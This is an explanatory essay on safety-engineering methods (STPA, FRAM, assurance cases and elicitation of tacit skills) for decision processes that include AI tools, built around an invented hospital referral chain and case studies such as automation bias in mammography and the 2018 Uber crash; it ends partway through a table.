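# Hazard analysis and assurance cases for decision processes that combine people, procedures and AI

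## Why the whole decision process is analysed and not only the AI tool

Hazard analysis and assurance cases are methods from safety engineering. Engineers use hazard analysis to find ways a system could cause harm before it does. They use an assurance case to set out, in a form outsiders can check, why they believe the system is safe enough. Engineers developed both methods through work on chemical plants, aircraft, nuclear reactors and weapons. Analysts now also apply them to processes that produce decisions, such as which patient a hospital sees first or which family receives a benefit. In such a process, information usually passes through several people, written procedures and software as it becomes a decision and then an action. This ordered set of people, procedures and tools is called a decision chain, and one of its links may now be an AI tool.

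The AI tool is the easiest part of the decision process to test, because a developer can run it on a few thousand old cases and report the share it got right. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, observe that safety work on AI is often limited to such technical measures. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on when the information reached the tool, who read the output, and what those people stopped doing once they had it.

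### A referral letter and its route through a hospital

An invented example will serve throughout. A family doctor examines a patient and writes a referral letter to a hospital. There an AI tool summarises the letter and ranks its urgency. A booking clerk arranges an appointment to match the ranking. A specialist reviews the ranking and can change it, in which case the clerk moves the appointment. On one line the chain runs:

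family doctor → referral letter → AI tool (summary and ranking) → booking clerk (appointment) → specialist (review of the ranking) → patient seen

The clerk also telephones the practice when a letter "reads wrong", for example when it asks for a routine appointment but mentions in passing the patient's third visit in a month. The call sometimes turns up a missing test result. No procedure mentions these calls, nobody asked the clerk to make them, and the managers may not know about them.

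Real referral processes have much the same weak points. *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019), the safety report for a British standard on what referral letters should contain, lists 34 potential hazards. They include a referral that never arrives, key information that the reader overlooks, and a letter that does not make clear who must act next.

### Losses, hazards and the argument that answers them

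A loss is an outcome that those affected will not accept. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, draw the notion widely: death and injury count, but so do environmental damage, a leak of sensitive information or a failed mission, if the people with a stake in the system find them unacceptable. A wrongful refusal of care fits easily. Two losses will do for the referral process:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers lasting harm.
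- L-2: A patient goes without specialist care to which they were entitled.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when conditions around it are unfavourable. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with a nuclear power plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the site of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. In the referral process the speed of the patient's illness plays the part of the wind. The hospital has no say over how fast a tumour grows. It does have a say over how long the patient waits. Three hazards follow, each with the losses it can lead to:

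- H-1: A patient who needs urgent care is waiting in the routine queue (L-1).
- H-2: A referral is open and nobody is responsible for its next step (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: The hospital is acting on information about the patient that is wrong or out of date (L-1, L-2).

The AI tool is deliberately left out of the wording of the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name individual components there, because an analyst who names a cause too early easily overlooks the others. H-1, for example, can occur because the tool ranks a case too low or because a letter sits in a tray for nine days. An analyst who recorded the ranking error as the hazard would look for ranking errors and might never consider the delayed letter.

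Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and their causes before harm occurs. Its methods include FRAM, which models a process as linked functions, and STPA, which treats safety as a control problem.

Risk usually means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The referral report's assessors used this meaning when they scored each hazard from 1 to 5 on a matrix of likelihood and consequence, and they treated 4 and 5 as unacceptable. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) prefers to define risk by how well a system's controls can keep its behaviour within safe limits. The disagreement comes from the difficulty of estimating likelihood. Engineers can estimate how often a certain kind of valve sticks because valves fail more or less at random, but Leveson and Thomas deny that people and software fail this way. It is hard to see, for example, how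 anyone could justify a number for the chance that the clerk does not pick up the telephone.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated context. The international standard reproduced in the *assurance case* entry from NIST, the United States standards agency, also requires that the assumptions be explicit and that others be able to audit the whole case. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry ties the claim to a given application in a given operating environment. So in the referral example, a sound case for the process at one hospital does not carry over to a second hospital with the same software if the clerks there never see the letters.

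The assurance case uses the list of hazards that the hazard analysis produces. Anyone who claims that the referral process is acceptably safe has to explain, for each of H-1, H-2 and H-3, what prevents the hazard or limits the damage, and give evidence that this works. If the analysts missed a hazard, the argument is incomplete, however much evidence there is about the others.

### How an accurate tool ends up in a harmful process

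Leveson and Thomas describe a day when Washington State's car ferries came to a standstill because rental cars could not be driven off them. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferries' movement triggered the devices in the parked cars. Nothing had broken, and every device had worked as its makers intended.

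Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the point to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of model performance.) They argue that benchmark scores for accuracy, fairness or "safety" describe a component, and that safe components do not by themselves make a system safe. They consider component tests necessary, but object to treating a good score as proof that the system around the model is safe.

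According to Leveson and Thomas, studying parts separately and then combining the results works when the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and have no feedback loops between them. A decision chain almost inevitably breaks these conditions. For example, a clerk reads a letter differently when there is a summary of it on the screen.

Even if the tool in the referral example ranks every letter correctly on the information in it, harm can still arise between the steps of the process. A blood result may reach the hospital two days after the letter, and nobody runs the ranking again. The specialist may take "routine" to mean that the patient has no urgent condition, when it means only that the letter contains no sign of urgency. A check may also stop without anyone noticing. The clerk used to call when a letter read wrong, but now works from the summary,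 which is fluent and orderly even when the letter is not, so the clerk sees nothing wrong and stops calling. A test of the tool's accuracy would not detect this, because the test does not include the clerk.

The specialist's review is supposed to catch remaining errors, but it can be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own correct judgement or over contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from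 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and the error rate was high, so the size of the drop may differ in a clinic, but wrong suggestions would probably still reduce accuracy there.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, which leaves clinicians less able to notice the errors that remain. A hospital that improves its ranking tool could therefore have fewer wrong rankings but a smaller chance that anyone spots each one. Whether patients benefit overall depends on the whole decision process, not only on the tool's accuracy.

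Even a good AI tool may do little to improve its users' decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference that chance could explain. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a higher score for the model alone would not by itself close the gap between its performance and that of doctors using it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work in which the benefit seemed larger when doctors had training in AI or when the model was part of a collaborative workflow.

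Gaps between the parts of a decision process led to a death in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the crash from 48 public reports. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and each time it could no longer use the record of her path to predict where she would go next. It registered an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but a built-in one-second delay, meant to reduce false alarms, held back any reaction. The operator heard an alarm 0.2 seconds before the collision. The system did not brake because its designers had assumed that the operator would. The emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car did not work while the self-driving system was on. Uber had cut the operators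 in each car from two to one five months earlier and had no formal way of monitoring whether the remaining one was watching the road.

The software was poor at recognising pedestrians, so it was part of the problem. But the delay, the missing brake and the single operator were each tolerable only if another part of the process could be relied on to catch the emergency, and none could.

Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, with the help of a risk-classification system. Many of the families fell deep into debt and had to sell homes or cars. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, blames both the algorithm, which discriminated by ethnicity and income, and the process around it. That process took no account of what a wrong classification would do to a family, and it lacked proper legal protection for people who disputed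 the verdict.

Accident studies only cover cases that ended in an accident, so they cannot measure how often parts that work individually fail in combination. They do show that such failures happen and that testing one part alone will not reveal them.

The whole process has no obvious boundary. The family doctor's training affects the referral letter, and so does the medical school's budget. Leveson and Thomas suggest drawing the boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. A hospital can specify what a referral letter must contain, so the analysis includes the letter but leaves out the medical school, which the hospital does not control.

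### What the written procedure leaves out

Analysts studying the whole decision process usually start from its documents, which describe only part of the work. Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, the process as procedures and managers describe it, from work-as-done, the process as people carry it out. *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* explains that the gap arises because organisations plan staff, equipment and protocols for the demand they expect, but the real demand never quite fits, so staff adjust on the spot. The gap therefore need not be a sign of indiscipline.

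Some of those adjustments are skills. A skill is undocumented if the written procedure omits it, whether or not its holder could describe it. It is tacit if people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. The clerk's telephone call is undocumented but not tacit, because the clerk could explain it to a new colleague in a sentence. Noticing that a letter reads wrong is also undocumented, and probably tacit, since the clerk may be unable to say what seemed wrong.

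An analyst working from the hospital's procedure would find a step in which the clerk receives a ranking and books an appointment. From that description, replacing the letter with a summary on the clerk's screen would appear harmless. This mistake is easy to make in ordinary practice. For example, the hazard workshop for the *Clinical Referral Information Standard* was a ninety-minute online meeting of three family doctors. A wider consultation included patients, nurses, social care staff and software suppliers, among others, but the report's list does not mention booking clerks.

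### Where the methods came from

According to Leveson, most of safety engineers' tools are 50 to 70 years old. They include fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it, and HAZOP, in which a team asks what would happen if a flow or pressure in each part of a plant departed from its intended value. Aviation regulators based their rules on similar reasoning and required the worst failures to be extremely improbable. The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988 and the public inquiry recommended that operators make their own argument for safety instead of ticking off prescribed measures. The systems approach came from defence, where engineers first applied systems theory,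 which studies how the parts of a whole interact, to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s.

The older hazard analysis tools work less well for systems that include computers. Leveson argues that software causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous, not by wearing out like a pump. Operators have also moved from running a process to supervising the automation that runs it, which demands more judgement and is harder to write down as a step-by-step procedure. Leveson expects AI to make all of these problems worse.

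Health care adopted these methods for its own software, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) is the standard in England for organisations that deploy such software. In the past few years, researchers have begun to apply the same thinking to AI. Dobbe defines an AI system as sociotechnical, meaning that it consists of the technical artefact and the people and institutions around it. Macrae sorts the sources of risk in the Uber crash into five categories (structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural), only one of which concerns the technology itself.

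Practice has moved more slowly. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects from a British programme set up to work out how to assure autonomous systems. A few used STPA or FRAM in their safety work, but only one, on an AI tool for the Welsh ambulance service, applied a method for understanding the wider work system the tool would join.

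## Modelling how the work is done

No procedure mentions the booking clerk's telephone calls, so an analyst can learn of them only by studying the work itself. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to record work as people carry it out and to study how its ordinary variations combine. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel introduced it in 2004 as a model of accidents and later made it a general method for describing how something gets done.

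Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, starts from the adjustments that staff make when real conditions do not match the plan. Because time, tools and information are limited, these adjustments are approximate. They are nearly always good enough, but the same kind of adjustment occasionally leads to a bad outcome. For example, a clerk who skims the tidier referral letters can finish the pile by lunchtime, usually without harm to any patient. Hollnagel concludes that to explain why a referral went wrong, an analyst should first find out how staff normally handle referrals successfully.

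The word "resonance" comes from physics, where small pushes at the right rhythm can make a structure swing violently. Hollnagel uses it to describe work in which variation in one part is rarely large enough to cause harm, but ordinary variations in several parts can coincide and amplify or dampen each other. The term is only an analogy here, because a hospital has no measurable natural frequency.

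### A model of the referral process

The analyst begins by listing functions. A function is an activity needed to produce some result, and a person, an organisation or a machine may carry it out. Hollnagel names each function with a verb, as in "to rank the referral", and advises starting with four to six main functions that cover the whole activity before going into detail. The analyst can list them in any order, because the model is not a flow chart.

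The analyst then describes each function by six aspects. Leon, Crowley and colleagues (2025) define them in *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care*, a study of how patients and staff manage insulin during hospital admission and discharge. The input starts the function, and the output is its result. A precondition must be in place before the function begins. Resources are what the function needs, such as equipment, skills or guidelines. Controls, such as regulations or software settings, govern the output. Time covers how timing affects the function, for example whether it has to come before another one.

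Each function is drawn as a hexagon with an aspect at each corner. A coupling is a line from the output of one function to a different aspect of another function. The table below describes three functions of the referral process when the AI tool is in place and the clerk can still see the letters.

| | To rank the referral (AI tool) | To query a doubtful letter (clerk) | To review the ranking (specialist) |
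|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Letter arrives | Ranked referral reaches the clerk for booking | Ranked referral appears on the review list |
| Output | Summary and ranking | Note of what the practice said | Confirmed or changed ranking |
| Precondition | Letter is in electronic form | Clerk has read the original letter | Clerk has booked an appointment |
| Resource | Test results received so far | Telephone; clerk's sense of how letters normally read | Summary, letter and any note from the clerk |
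| Control | Hospital's urgency criteria | None in writing | Hospital's urgency criteria |
| Time | Within minutes of arrival | Practice's opening hours | Twice-weekly review session |
| Usual variation | Less precise when the letter is vague or a result is still to come | Prompt on quiet days, late or left out on busy ones | Careful or cursory, sometimes days late |

The tool's output is the input to both of the other functions, and the clerk's note is a resource for the specialist.

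Filling in the cells helps to expose gaps, because everything a function needs must have a source. The clerk can query a doubtful letter only after reading the original, so another function has to give the clerk the original. If the hospital plans to show clerks only the summary, the analyst will find no function that supplies this precondition.

Damen and colleagues found a gap of this sort in their study of blood thinners before heart surgery, one of five FRAM studies re-examined in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare* (Sujan, Pickup and colleagues, 2022). Patients had to change their medication some days before the operation, but nothing in the process prompted them, and the hospital relied on their memory. Staff also kept private checklists and notebooks to catch mistakes. Colleagues often did not know about these, so the checks might not be done when the person who kept them was away.

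Hollnagel goes further and claims that the method ensures a complete model wherever the analyst begins, which seems too strong. Leon and colleagues drew on documents, 85 hours of observation, interviews and two focus groups, and still had to add two functions after comparing their model with incident reports. An analyst who follows the couplings can find only functions connected to something already in the model. Nothing in the official referral process depends on the clerk's calls, so an analyst could fill in every cell for the official steps without discovering the calls.

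The bottom row of the table belongs to the second step, in which the analyst describes how each output normally varies. Leon and colleagues looked for variation in accuracy and in timing, including functions that people perform too early, too late or not at all. In the third step, the analyst traces what happens when these variations combine by working through particular scenarios, which FRAM users call instantiations of the model.

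Suppose a letter arrives on a Monday, two days before the patient's blood result. The tool ranks the case as routine, which is correct on the information available. The clerk notices something odd in the letter but has sixty more to book, and the practice's line is engaged. The specialist sees a routine ranking with no note attached, assumes that nobody had any doubts, and confirms it at a glance. All three functions have stayed within their usual range, yet a patient who needs urgent care is waiting in the routine queue, which is hazard H-1. On a quieter day, the clerk gets through to the practice, learns that a blood result is due, and adds a note. The specialist reads the note, opens the letter and waits for the result, so the clerk's call compensates for a ranking based on incomplete information.

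The fourth step is to decide which variations to damp and which to protect. The hospital could damp the first variation by rerunning the ranking whenever a new result arrives. The clerk's calls vary too, but forbidding them would remove a check that sometimes works. It would be better to keep the original letter on the clerk's screen and leave time for the calls.

Organisations can reduce variation in how work is done without telling staff to be more careful. Sujan and colleagues describe a study of mislabelled blood samples in four Scottish hospitals, a problem that training and new procedures had not permanently solved. Based on a FRAM model, the team proposed measures that included prompt repair of the label printers. The hospitals never fully carried out or evaluated the proposals because staff and priorities changed.

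### Infusions in an intensive care unit

In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) studied how staff give patients intravenous drugs and fluids in a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands. Members of the unit wanted to know how automation could help, and the team set out first to understand the existing work. Clinicians with backgrounds in nursing, pharmacy and anaesthesia worked with specialists in safety, health service IT and human factors, and everyone on the team was both a participant and an author. They met about once a month between September 2018 and May 2019, and the clinicians took the others through the process on foot and showed them the pumps.

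Their model has 38 functions in seven areas: ordering the drug, preparing it, dealing with the patient and visitors, giving the drug, double-checking, monitoring and recording, and the unit's wider activity, such as a doctor leaving to help in an emergency on another ward.

Nurses in this unit sometimes gave a drug before a doctor had written the prescription, which reverses the official sequence. In an emergency, a doctor might give the order aloud and write it down afterwards. A nurse might also see that a continuous infusion was about to run out, find no doctor free to renew it, and continue it in the expectation that an order would follow. In both cases the nurse then had to make sure that the order was written, a task that is not part of the official sequence.

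Other variations arose because patients had too few access sites for their infusions. A very sick patient may need 10 to 20 infusions at once, some of which must not share a line. Nurses decided which drugs to give first, and sometimes infused one faster than normal to free the line for the next. They might use an access site that showed early signs of infection if delaying an urgent drug seemed worse.

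The second nurse's check of each infusion varied most visibly. It could be independent or a quick joint confirmation, it could come after the drug had started, and sometimes it did not happen. This is partly because the unit's policies conflict. Nurses should not leave their own patient, but they have to leave to check a colleague's infusion. Nurses resolved this conflict by judging the risk, and would ask for or insist on a fuller check if they felt uneasy about a drug or about how stressed a colleague looked.

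Furniss and colleagues refuse to call any of this variation error. They deliberately left out the standard lists of error types used in methods such as SHERPA, although they accept that such failures matter. They argue that labelling an action as an error too early would cut the inquiry short. Anyone who has already classed a brief check as a lapse is unlikely to ask what the nurse did with the time saved, or which rule made the full check impractical. They think the variation exists because the system contains contradictions that nobody can easily remove, and people need room to cope with them.

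A developer working from the written procedure might build a system that releases no drug without a formal prescription. Furniss and colleagues warn that such a system could be disastrous in an emergency. They are also wary of turning the nurses' order of priority into a fixed rule, because a nurse may sensibly give a quick, less critical drug before a slow, critical one.

The argument justifies postponing judgement, but it doesn't show that the variations are safe. The study covered one unit and didn't measure patient outcomes, and the clinician most closely involved in the analysis was a single nurse. Someone still has to decide whether using a doubtful access site is acceptable, and how often. The model shows why people do it, and a ban imposed without understanding that reason might delay urgent drugs.

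### Wound dressings in Munich

The infusion team relied mostly on what its members knew and could describe. In *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026) also measured the work directly, to find out what a robot would need to do to help with wound care. They followed 28 dressing changes on a surgical ward in Munich, all after gallbladder removals or hernia repairs. The textbook procedure has eight steps: prepare the materials, disinfect hands, remove the old dressing, disinfect hands again, clean the wound, apply a sterile dressing, fix it in place and dispose of the waste.

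The researchers fitted a barcode scanner to the dressing trolley to record which materials staff used and when. They recorded communication by pressing keys during the procedure to mark events such as a request to the assistant or the assistant waiting with an item. They had first tried to record how long each person spoke, but gave this up because the clinician and the patient talked almost constantly and the assistant hardly spoke. They used the scans and key presses to build a FRAM model of the work, with the scanned materials as resources. They then interviewed a medical student, a senior physician and a hygiene expert about the reasons for what the researchers had seen.

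Many of the handovers were silent. The assistant stood beside the clinician with the item ready, waited briefly, and handed it over when the clinician moved to take it. Assistants rarely asked questions, and interviewees said this was to avoid interrupting.

None of the eight textbook steps mentions an assistant. A robot designed from them would gather the materials only at the start, but a human assistant may not know what is needed until the wound is visible. The robot would probably need a separate instruction for every item, while an experienced assistant who knows that cleaning comes next brings gauze and forceps together. If the robot waited for spoken requests, it would miss many of the moments when the clinician wanted something, and announcing that it was ready would interrupt the conversation with the patient. The interviewees liked the idea of a robot that took the initiative,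 but patients might lose trust in a clinician if they heard the robot correct a mistake, even when the robot was right. The interviewees wanted it to make suggestions instead, and the hygiene expert proposed going through the materials with the robot before anyone approached the bed.

These requirements are for a robot that Stabenow and colleagues have not yet tested, and they come from two kinds of operation on one ward. The key presses also record only that a handover was silent, not how the assistant knew when to make it. Finding that out takes interview methods designed to draw out skills that people have trouble describing.

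### Whether FRAM is practical

FRAM diagrams quickly become hard to read. Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 68 health care studies in *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare* and found an average of 22.7 functions per diagram, with wide variation. A model of brain surgery by Patriarca and colleagues had 64 functions, and Sujan and colleagues report that it soon became overwhelming. Analysts can group functions, study only one part of the process in detail, or show staff a simpler picture.

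Clinicians at two Dutch hospitals found full FRAM diagrams confusing, so Luijcks, Visser and colleagues (2025), in *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects*, removed the hexagons and arranged the work from left to right. The clinicians then suggested several improvements to the handling of blood thinners around surgery, and the hospitals tried two of them for six weeks. One was a meeting about each patient's medication a week before the operation. Staff at one hospital liked it. At the other, a surgeon saw little point in continuing after discovering that the planner who scheduled operations was already monitoring the medication closely. The simpler diagram was usable, but a left-to-right layout loses some of the cross-links that distinguish FRAM from a flow chart.

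Another complaint is that two analysts can draw different models of the same work. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* (2026), a study of infusions in a veterinary hospital, notes that the difference between two of the six aspects, precondition and resource, can seem a matter of wording. Sujan and colleagues respond by separating two uses of the method. In computational FRAM, the analyst tries to describe the process as it objectively is, sometimes with numbers, and competent analysts should arrive at largely similar models. In reflexive FRAM, the model is an interpretation of what people said about their work, so different analysts may reasonably produce different accounts, provided they examine how their own assumptions shaped those accounts.

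The reflexive answer is convincing when the aim is to help a team understand its own work, but it is less useful for an assurance case. If one analyst's model includes the clerk's calls, another's leaves them out, and both count as sound, neither model can be used to show that the search for hazards was complete.

FRAM also does not rank risks. Its fourth step just advises analysts to monitor and control variation, which Sujan and colleagues call significantly underspecified. Patriarca and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a computational version. They surveyed 15 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses about how much each function varied, turned the answers into probability distributions, and ran a simulation. They then placed each coupling on a grid, the Variability Impact Matrix, whose axes are how likely a function is to resonate and how many later functions depend on it. Communication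 problems scored highest on both, and the surgical team agreed on four points where it would pause and coordinate.

This kind of ranking helps a team decide what to discuss first. It does not rank risk in the usual sense, because neither axis of the grid measures how badly a patient could be hurt, and the probabilities are based on the impressions of 15 people. In the referral process, a minor booking error that affected many later steps could score above a rare failure that delayed a cancer diagnosis. An analyst would still have to compare the results with the list of losses and hazards.

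This kind of modelling takes time. The brain surgery study took 320 person-hours over about two months. Van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026), in *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis*, interviewed 63 staff and built 17 models to study how nine Dutch hospital wards check patients' medication before discharge. Eight wards could not arrange a meeting about the results in the planned period. All but one eventually proposed or made changes, but only one wrote them up in an action plan. Pandemic workloads were part of the reason, and some staff also thought the problem was someone else's responsibility. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that the method is valuable for starting a discussion but not easy to implement.

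Many analysts stop early to save effort. In the review of 68 studies, 23 did not describe how functions vary, and only 20 reported something from all four steps. The Dutch blood-thinner project left out the variability steps on purpose, and its researchers ask whether a team that wants to improve a process needs them. A good map of the work may be enough for that aim. A hazard analysis does need the variability steps. In the Monday example, no single function looked dangerous, and the danger appeared only when the analyst put the three variations together.

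It is not yet known whether FRAM makes patients safer. Van Dijk and colleagues planned a randomised trial to measure its effect on safety, with wards starting at staggered times, but the pandemic forced them to drop that part. It is also unclear how much the modelling adds to the conversations that go into it. For a Scottish study of why dentists seldom apply a protective varnish to children's teeth, researchers interviewed 43 people and built a model of 33 functions. Sujan and colleagues suggest that asking dentists what got in their way might have led to similar recommendations.

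## Finding and representing skills that nobody has written down

After finding a skill that no procedure mentions, such as the Munich assistants' sense of when to hand over an item, an analyst still has to learn what it consists of and record it in the analysis in a form others can check. How far the analyst can do this depends on why the skill is missing from the documents.

### Why a skill is not on paper

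The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people can know more than they can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider stays upright by steering into each fall, along a curve that depends on the lean and the speed. Physicists can write this as a formula, but few cyclists know it, and it would not help a beginner stay on.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided the idea into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

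Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, because of how they deal with each other. They may want to keep it to themselves, or assume everyone already knows it. The clerk, for example, may not have mentioned the telephone calls because each one delays the next booking. An analyst can obtain this knowledge by asking, if the clerk has no reason to fear the consequences. Collins calls it tacit, although in the narrower sense of the word it is only undocumented.

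Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains can do. Examples include balancing a bicycle and spotting a flat growth on live video of a patient's bowel. Experts can show these skills and learners can pick them up through practice, but a written description will not pass them on. A machine may still be able to do the task. Engineers have trained software on labelled images to find such growths, so no doctor had to explain how they see them.

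Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group. Collins contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding in traffic, where the rider has to know what other road users in that city expect. Similarly, a clerk may know that "I would be grateful for your opinion" is a courtesy from one family doctor and a sign of worry from another. This knowledge goes out of date when a doctor retires or a practice starts drafting its letters with AI, so any description of it needs a date, and the clerk has to stay in contact with the practices to keep the skill.

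Noticing that a letter "reads wrong" probably draws on all of these. One way to find out how much of this skill can be written down is to record everything the clerk can say about it, give the description to a newcomer, and see whether the newcomer picks out the same letters.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure the part of human judgement that is hard to put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had accepted, rewarded or voted for, including research papers, computer code, news articles and jokes. They compared two ways of predicting those choices. One used only criteria that a program could check or a language model could apply from a written description. The other also used a model trained on the texts themselves. The stated criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the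 fuller model could predict in software, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61% to 85% in peer review, fiction and humour. The gap tended to be wider when more people took part in the judgement, which fits Collins's account of collective knowledge. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge. They also studied only texts that people judged on their merits, and such judgements are quite different from a clerk's suspicion that a fact is missing.

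### Methods for drawing a skill out

Watching people work reveals habits that they would not think to mention, but it reveals little about their reasons and easily misses rare events. If a clerk queries one letter in a hundred, an observer who watches the clerk handle sixty letters has a better than even chance of seeing no queries. The observer would need to watch about 300 letters being handled to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

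Interviews can cover earlier events. In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, an interviewer takes an expert through one past incident several times. The clerk might choose the day a call uncovered a missing blood result. The clerk first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then goes over it again to build a timeline and mark the points where the clerk could have acted differently. On the next pass, the interviewer asks what the clerk noticed at each point, what they expected to find and what else they considered. On the last pass, the interviewer changes the facts and asks, for example, whether the clerk would have called if the letter had come from another practice, or whether a new clerk would have noticed the problem.

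This method identifies cues and the situations in which they mattered. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it in the early 1990s with nurses who cared for premature babies, and the nurses described signs of infection that the medical literature of the time did not list. It works less well for routine skill, because people do not remember uneventful days. People also remember events as more orderly than they were, so the clerk may give a sensible reason that was not the real one.

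Applied cognitive task analysis, which Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published in 1998, is a shorter procedure for interviewers who are not psychologists. The expert first divides the job into a few steps and marks those that need difficult judgement. The interviewer then asks for examples of particular kinds of expertise, such as noticing that something is absent or improvising when equipment fails. Finally, the expert works through a made-up case. The interviewer records the results in a table that lists each difficult judgement, why it is difficult, the mistakes newcomers make and the cues experts use.

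The procedure's weakness is that the expert decides which steps are difficult, and a step that has become automatic no longer feels difficult. Richard Clark, Maura Sullivan and their colleagues asked surgeons to describe procedures they performed regularly, then compared each account with a fuller one assembled from interviews with several experts. The surgeons typically left out more than half of a procedure's decisions when they described it unaided. An analyst should therefore interview more than one clerk. The combined account shows what a single interview missed, but it still lacks anything that every expert left out.

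The psychologist George Kelly introduced repertory grids in the 1950s to study how people see those around them. The analyst gives the clerk three old letters and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The clerk might answer that two "get to the point" and one "wanders". The analyst turns the answer into a scale, repeats the exercise with other letters, and asks the clerk to rate every letter on every scale. Comparing the ratings with the letters the clerk would query may reveal a pattern that the clerk could not have stated. The grid records the clerk's own distinctions, but only those that the chosen letters happen to bring out, and it does not cover timing or workload.

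Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a related technique for finding where a written rule stops working. They compare a case in which the rule worked with a similar case in which it failed, and look for a single difference that explains the change. The rule "book the appointment as ranked" might have worked for a patient with back pain who had seen the doctor once, but failed for one who had gone back three times in a month. The number of recent visits can then become a question for every letter, and if the letter does not contain the answer, someone has to ask the practice. Li and Zhao argue that this also gives the person in the process a definite job, which an instruction such as "refer complex cases to a human" does not. The technique suits the part of the clerk's skill that depends on a variable that can be named, but leaves the rest unwritten.

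### AI interviewers and reluctant experts

Interviewing takes a lot of skilled people's time, and several researchers now want AI systems to do part of it. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) describes a design for energy companies whose senior engineers are about to retire. Each engineer would give interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and talk aloud while solving problems. A language model would then extract facts, rules of thumb and warning signs from the transcripts and from old reports and emails. The engineer would check each item, and colleagues could later query the collection.

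The design has no results yet. Cervera expects accuracy above 85%, but that figure would measure whether the system's answers match what the expert knows, not how much the expert never mentioned. Cervera also accepts that experts who explain themselves poorly will contribute less, and that the design leaves out knowledge that exists only in a team. The design would have a further problem in the referral process, because the clerk's calls leave no text for a model to read.

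Experts may also prefer not to share what they know. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 professionals a realistic task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. The participants explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model condensed this into a list of knowledge points, which the participants could correct before deciding whether to release the material to their organisation. Thirty of 31 agreed when the intended users were other professionals, compared with 23 of 30 when the intended users were AI systems.

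Participants in the AI group expected to lose more influence and more control over how their knowledge was interpreted, and some said they feared being replaced. Those who agreed to AI use released their conversations less often than their finished work or written reasoning. The sample was small and nobody's job depended on their answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It could easily be larger in a hospital that has just announced it is automating its booking office.

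Refusals matter to a hazard analysis because they are unlikely to be random. The clerk whose judgement is hardest to replace has the most to lose by explaining it. Song and colleagues found that people expected to be more willing to share if they kept control of the material and received credit for it. The hospital could promise to use the clerk's account only to protect patients, and not to train the tool. It would have to keep that promise, because other clerks would soon hear if it did not.

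### Four ways to enter the clerk's call in an analysis

Once the analyst knows about the clerk's habit, they can record it in several ways. A FRAM model shows it as a function. In STPA it appears in the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back to them. A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and can show the habit as a barrier on a line between them. An assurance case can list the habit as an assumption.

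| Form | How the clerk's call appears |
|---|---|
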